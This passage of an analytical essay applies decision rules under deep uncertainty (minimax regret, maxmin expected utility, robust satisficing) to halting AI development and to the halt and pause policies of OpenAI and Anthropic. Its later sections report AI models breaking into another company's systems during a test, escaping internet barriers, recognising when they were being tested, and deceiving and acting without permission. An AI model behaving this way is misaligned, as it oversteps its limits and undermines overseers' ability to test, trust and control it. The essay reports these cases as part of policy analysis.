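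Lempert and David Robalino used the method to ask whether governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax. They built a simulation of people and firms choosing how to use energy, and set a plausible range for each number they were unsure of. A search program picked 1,611 combinations of these numbers to represent the possible futures. The researchers found the five numbers that mattered most to the decision, and compared the regret of a tax, a subsidy and a mixture of both in each future.

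The mixture could do better than the tax alone if people had different preferences and either the new technologies got cheaper with scale or people learned about them by using them. In the last step of the method, analysts search for futures in which the favoured policy fails, so that they can improve it and run the comparison again.

A very small version for AI could compare continuing, halting and a half-scale programme, using the previous example's gain of 5 and loss of 25. It would have 30 scenarios, with the probability of catastrophe rising from 0.5% to 15% in steps of 0.5 percentage points. An option is acceptable in a scenario if its expected utility is within 3 of the best option's. The last column shows the results when the analyst adds 30 more scenarios with probabilities between 0.5% and 2%.

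| Option | Acceptable in the first 30 scenarios | Acceptable in all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 20 | 50 |
| Half scale | 26 | 26 |
| Halt | 17 | 17 |

The half-scale programme wins before the addition and continuing wins after it, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Counting scenarios treats them as equally likely, so the result depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities, as it did under the principle of insufficient reason.

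One of two challenges that Mogensen and Thorstad raise is that a measure of how robust a policy is looks like a probability, which deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. They suggest that this challenge may be answerable. One way to avoid counting scenarios is to require an option to be acceptable in all of them. The half-scale programme passes that test if the tolerance for regret is at least 4.6, while continuing needs 7 and halting needs 9.45. But choosing the option that passes with the smallest tolerance is the same as minimising the largest regret.

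The other challenge is to explain why a chooser should settle for "good enough" instead of looking for the most robust option by some stricter standard. Mogensen and Thorstad draw on approval voting, in which voters can support every candidate they find acceptable. It is often said to prevent similar candidates from splitting the vote. Suppose each of the first 30 scenarios counts as one vote for the option that does best in it. The half-scale programme gets 18 votes and continuing gets 12. If a programme at a scale of 0.4 is added, it takes most of the half-scale programme's votes, and continuing wins. Under approval voting the half-scale programme still wins, because both limited programmes are acceptable in most scenarios.

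### A rival to expected utility?

Mogensen and Thorstad distinguish the tools from the norm of robust satisficing. The tools mainly help people to frame a decision, and someone who maximises expected utility can use them too. Robalino and Lempert, for example, mapped which probabilities would favour each climate policy, much as in a break-even analysis. The norm, however, can conflict with expected utility. In the first 30 scenarios it favours the half-scale programme, even though, at the best estimate of 5%, that programme has an expected utility of 3.5 and continuing has 4.5.

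Mogensen and Thorstad cite long-term threats, including AI, as reasons to study such methods. Analysts using the method usually invite people to suggest new policies and dangers, which would be useful because the list of possible harms from AI is incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues' disaster stories could supply some of the scenarios. But Robalino and Lempert could constrain many of their numbers with data and economic theory, and there would be little of either for a simulation of how people lose control of a superhuman AI. Running that simulation thousands of times would mostly reproduce its builders' assumptions.

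The method is better suited to parts of the problem that people understand. For example, analysts could simulate how long it would take to detect a secret training run, or what happens to a pause if one country leaves it.

### Preparing to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) assess that request in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. They find some evidence that AI is taking over the work of AI researchers, but less evidence about how much this will speed up progress. Anthropic's tests suggest that its models have been improving faster recently, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up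 as of August 2026.

IFP wants the government to decide in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous, but it does not recommend slowing down now. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, incentives would steer its computing power and staff towards safety research, defences or practical uses of existing AI. Even "paced" research could produce faster progress than today's. IFP warns that a government caught unprepared might respond to public alarm with a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

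Its 23 recommendations are meant to be "low-regret". Fist and Khan write on the blog Noahpinion that they looked for policies with minimal downside if the risks prove overblown. They also wanted the policies to target serious and irreversible harms, and to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising cautious companies and countries, or creating powers that someone is likely to misuse.

Several of the recommendations would make a future halt easier to carry out. Companies would disclose how much of their research is done by AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's centre of AI expertise, would get at least $84 million a year. Government and industry would build a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify, and the US would use its talks with China to prepare ways of checking compliance. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) values this flexibility,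 writing in *Import AI 468* that the proposals would give countries more options.

### How low is the regret?

People usually call a policy low-regret if it loses little when the danger turns out not to be real. Formal regret also counts how far the policy falls short of the best option if the danger is real. Suppose preparing to halt lowers utility by 0.1 whatever happens. If AI is dangerous, there is a 30% chance of a clear warning in time, and only a government that has prepared can then halt. In the AI table, continuing with preparation has an expected utility of 9.9 if AI would go well and −70.1 if it would not.

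| Option | Probability 0.5% | Probability 5% | Probability 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unprepared | 9.45 | 4.5 | −6.5 |
| Continue and prepare | 9.5 | 5.9 | −2.1 |
| Halt now | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Preparing is better than continuing unprepared at every probability in the range. Expected utility and minimax regret over the range both recommend preparing, the latter because its largest regret, 2.1, is the smallest of any option's. E-admissibility and maximality permit preparing and rule out continuing unprepared. IFP's label is therefore accurate in one formal sense.

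Maxmin expected utility still recommends a halt, because even a prepared government loses 2.1 in the worst case. The state-based rules also recommend a halt, because if AI is dangerous and no warning comes, the prepared government ends up at −100.1, slightly worse than if it had spent nothing.

Preparing to halt also makes continuing more attractive, because it raises the halting threshold from 9.1% to 12.4%. With a probability range that ends at 10%, a government using maxmin expected utility would halt if it could not prepare and continue if it could. Someone who thinks warnings will come too late therefore has reason to distrust such preparations, even though they are meant to make halting possible.

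The evidence for the 30% matters for the same reason. If a government has ruled out halting now and the chance of a timely warning might be zero, maxmin expected utility recommends not preparing, just as it recommended that Jones's planner spend nothing on safety. A lowest credible chance of 0.7% is enough to change this. Bewley's rule sets a higher bar if continuing unprepared is the status quo. Preparation must then be worthwhile even when the probability of catastrophe is 0.5%, which requires at least a 20% chance of a warning.

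Preparation can cost little money and still do harm. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) points out that regulating a risk brings harms of its own. A false alarm is one such harm. If 10% of safe systems also set off the warning, and each false alarm led to a permanent halt, preparation would be worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe was above about 3.5%. It would still be worthwhile at the best estimate of 5%, but no longer at every probability in the range.

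IFP's list also includes measures that would help AI development grow, such as securing enough electricity and ensuring that companies can build data centres. IFP argues that a longer American lead would give the US more time and leverage to manage the risks. These measures seem to have little downside if AI is safe, and many people would want them anyway, but they could bring the danger closer if AI is dangerous. In the AI table, raising the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point lowers expected utility by 1.1, which is 11 times the assumed loss from preparing to halt.

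## Which rules do actual halting policies follow?

AI companies have paused training runs, delayed releases and published conditions for doing so again. None of them has said that it follows maxmin expected utility, minimax regret or any other formal rule, so matching a policy to a rule requires interpretation. A single pause is rarely enough to identify the rule, because several rules could recommend it. The wording of a policy is more informative because it specifies what evidence triggers a halt and what has to happen before work resumes.

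### When a company cannot rule out the danger

OpenAI ranks dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. The version introduced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for a model with "Critical" capability. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

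OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow the release, and that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed one of its own models over cyber concerns.

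OpenAI's trigger depends on the top of the range of estimates, as maxmin expected utility does, rather than the best estimate, so it could apply without OpenAI believing that Astra was probably Critical. As a precaution, the company had already treated a model it released in February 2026 as High in cybersecurity.

Anthropic used the same reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3. It had not established that the model could seriously help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. According to the change log in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this reasoning came from a requirement, in place since October 2024, to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each danger level.

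The next table shows what these decisions stopped.

| Decision | What stopped | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3, May 2025 | answers to a narrow set of dangerous requests | release of Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | some harmful cyber requests | release of the model |
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical in Astra, August 2026 | internal Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Astra work that met them |
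| OpenAI slows training, August 2026 | some training for two weeks, and the largest planned run until 28 August | smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI finds that Astra is Critical, September 2026 | general access to its advanced cyber abilities | release of Astra |

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for its actions) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives uncertainty about Astra and an incident that had already happened as its two reasons for slowing down. In July, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

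Most of these triggers led to safeguards, and an expected-utility maximiser might have added the same ones. Suppose safeguards cut the probability of catastrophe by 80% and lower utility by *c*. Expected utility, using the best estimate of 5%, recommends safeguards if *c* is below 4.4 and continuing without them if it is higher. Maxmin expected utility, using 15%, recommends safeguards if *c* is below 6.7 and a halt if it is higher. Both rules therefore recommend safeguards when *c* is below 4.4. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, but nobody has converted such figures into a value for *c*. The decision to add safeguards therefore does not show which rule the company follows.

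### From suspicion to release

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. It also said that OpenAI would release the model soon, at first limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI was more certain of the danger but was relaxing its restrictions, because the decision now depended on whether the safeguards would hold.

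OpenAI's evidence came from tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built traps based on the Hugging Face incident, using the hardest tasks from the same evaluation. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

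Someone following maxmin expected utility would use the lowest credible estimate of how well the safeguards work. According to Rodriguez, safety testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. If it recognised tests at random, a dangerous model would still have revealed itself in some of them. But if it recognised specifically the tests meant to trap it, its clean record would be weak evidence of safety.

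OpenAI's standard for release is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The post does not say whether OpenAI judges this by a best estimate or by the worst credible case, so the company may be using the top of the range to decide when to become cautious and something closer to a best estimate to decide when to stop.

Other halts followed failures that OpenAI had observed. In July 2026, the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI restored access, with limits, once it had new tests and monitoring. On 20 September, a model in training got past barriers meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology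 site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Later that month the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. These decisions reveal little about attitudes to ambiguity, because a company maximizing expected utility could also stop once a failure had raised the estimated risk.

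### Conditions that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did.

Version 3.0 changed this in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The new commitments apply in three situations and do not cover the case in the last row of the table.

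| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model | delay as needed until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | delay as needed to match them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost | try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
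| Competitors are close behind and some are careless | none |

By July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

These conditions amount to comparing what would happen after a halt with what would happen without one. The old policy fits a table in which halting is worth 0. Under the new policy, the value of halting depends on who builds the system instead. Suppose Anthropic's system has a 5% risk of catastrophe, and a rival would build one with the same benefits and a 7% risk if Anthropic stopped. Halting is then worth 10 − 110 × 0.07 = 2.3, and continuing is worth 10 − 110 × 0.05 = 4.5. Anthropic may have kept the same decision rule and changed only its view of what a halt would achieve.

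The comparison's weakness is that it can justify continuing at any level of risk. If the risk were 50% with continuing and 52% with halting, continuing would still be better, at −45 against −47.2. Every laboratory that thinks its rivals are slightly more careless can reason this way, and they all continue even though a joint halt would be worth 0. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem and recommends that third parties govern all the leading developers. It also promises to say so when its models pose a high absolute risk. If a decision to continue relies heavily on what rivals are doing, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report.

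OpenAI's 2025 framework has a narrower clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise. Whether this condition can be met depends on the type of harm. Attackers who can already use an unprotected model may gain little from a second one, but each additional system adds another chance of losing control. Two systems with independent risks of 5% have a combined risk of 9.75%, which is above the halting threshold if the second adds no benefit.

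Anthropic's commitments also require "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. When it cannot tell, it has no obligation to delay. This resembles Bewley's status quo rule, with continuing as the status quo. Uncertainty about how dangerous a model is, by contrast, leads to more caution.

By their own accounts, both companies have gone further than these clauses required. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, reports OpenAI's statement that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents.

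### Who has to prove what?

A different kind of policy forbids development until someone has made the case for it. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it.

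The consensus condition works like Bewley's rule with halting as the status quo, except that it requires broad consensus rather than unanimity. It was far from met in the 2022 tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 12% or more. The public support condition has no counterpart in the formal rules. It requires consent, so even if everyone agreed that the risk was 0.1%, the ban would remain until the public accepted that risk. This reverses Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof.

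In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied a similar burden of proof to the AI industry, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

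IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and that each could veto the run. Suppose three managers put the probability of catastrophe at 2%, 5% and 12%. A company that maximised expected utility using their average, 6.3%, would continue, but the third manager would veto the run because 12% is above the 9.1% threshold. If every reviewer uses that threshold, the veto system gives the same result as maxmin expected utility with the reviewers' estimates as the set of probabilities.

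The result is only as cautious as the most worried reviewer. The reviewers all work for the company, so their estimates may cover a narrower range than those of outside experts. To counter this, the guidelines make the managers in charge of a run answerable for its safety case in their performance reviews.

A safety case also needs a standard for what counts as "acceptably safe". OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Reviewers might never approve a run if they demanded that rigour now, and might block very few if they accepted much less.

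InfoCom describes proposals by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to apply the same burden of proof across the industry. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. The levels could rise as confidence in safety methods grew, which resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's moving limit.

The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the limit. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

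### Government guidance and a general case for slowing

Farber wants to supplement Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance for American regulators, with alpha-maxmin. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to reinstate it. Under the 2003 version, an agency should consider more research before making a rule if uncertainty significantly affects the conclusion about net benefits.

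This advice affects the choice between halting and continuing because AI development continues by default while an agency studies whether to restrict it. According to the circular, more information is especially valuable when a decision involves irreversible investments. But with AI, developers may take the irreversible step while the agency waits.

Martin Wolf of the Financial Times argues for the opposite default in a 2026 column, published in The Irish Times as *‘I told you so’ will be too late*. He thinks slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. He describes three possible futures without assigning them probabilities. The worries may turn out to be exaggerated. A disaster that people survive may lead to strict regulation, as the thalidomide scandal did for medicines. Or the catastrophe may come first, when it is too late for precautions.

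Wolf doesn't rely on extinction, since he thinks swarms of rogue agents taking over large parts of the internet would be bad enough. He also doesn't estimate how much slowing down would sacrifice, and his conclusion depends on it. Suppose slowing AI halves the loss from a catastrophe to 50, but also reduces the gain from success. In a choice between slowing and carrying on at full speed, expected utility with a 5% chance of catastrophe favours slowing if the reduction is below about 2.6. Maxmin expected utility favours it up to about 8.8. Wolf's advice therefore follows from the standard rule if the reduction is small, but otherwise he needs either a cautious rule or a higher estimate of the risk.

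He expects little to happen, because companies will not restrain themselves and governments will use national security as an excuse. He also reports the suspicion that company leaders who call for a slowdown want to escape a costly race or form a cartel.

### What the policies leave out

OpenAI's strictest precaution applies to individual training runs and tests. If its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Doubt therefore always leads to a halt, but the halt loses little. If pausing loses 0.01 units of utility and a real violation would lose 10, pausing maximizes expected utility whenever the chance that the alarm is real is above 0.1%. OpenAI ended its longer, more disruptive halts once it judged that its safeguards were good enough. A company maximizing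 expected utility could follow this pattern without any aversion to ambiguity, as long as its estimates were reasonable.

The cut-offs are also less stable than in the formal rules. In February 2026 Anthropic set its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. By July the threshold was a set of models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of progress that was probably due to automation. Anthropic explained that the threshold had been difficult to make measurable, and it publishes every change. But a company that can redefine its threshold as its models approach it has not made the commitment that a consistent plan requires.

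None of these policies gives a probability range for catastrophe or puts a value on what would be lost by halting. Anthropic's risk reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but the policy does not require numbers. When a company declares a model safe enough to release, it could mean that catastrophe is unlikely on its best estimate, or that even the highest credible probability of catastrophe is acceptable. In the running example, only the first claim is true.
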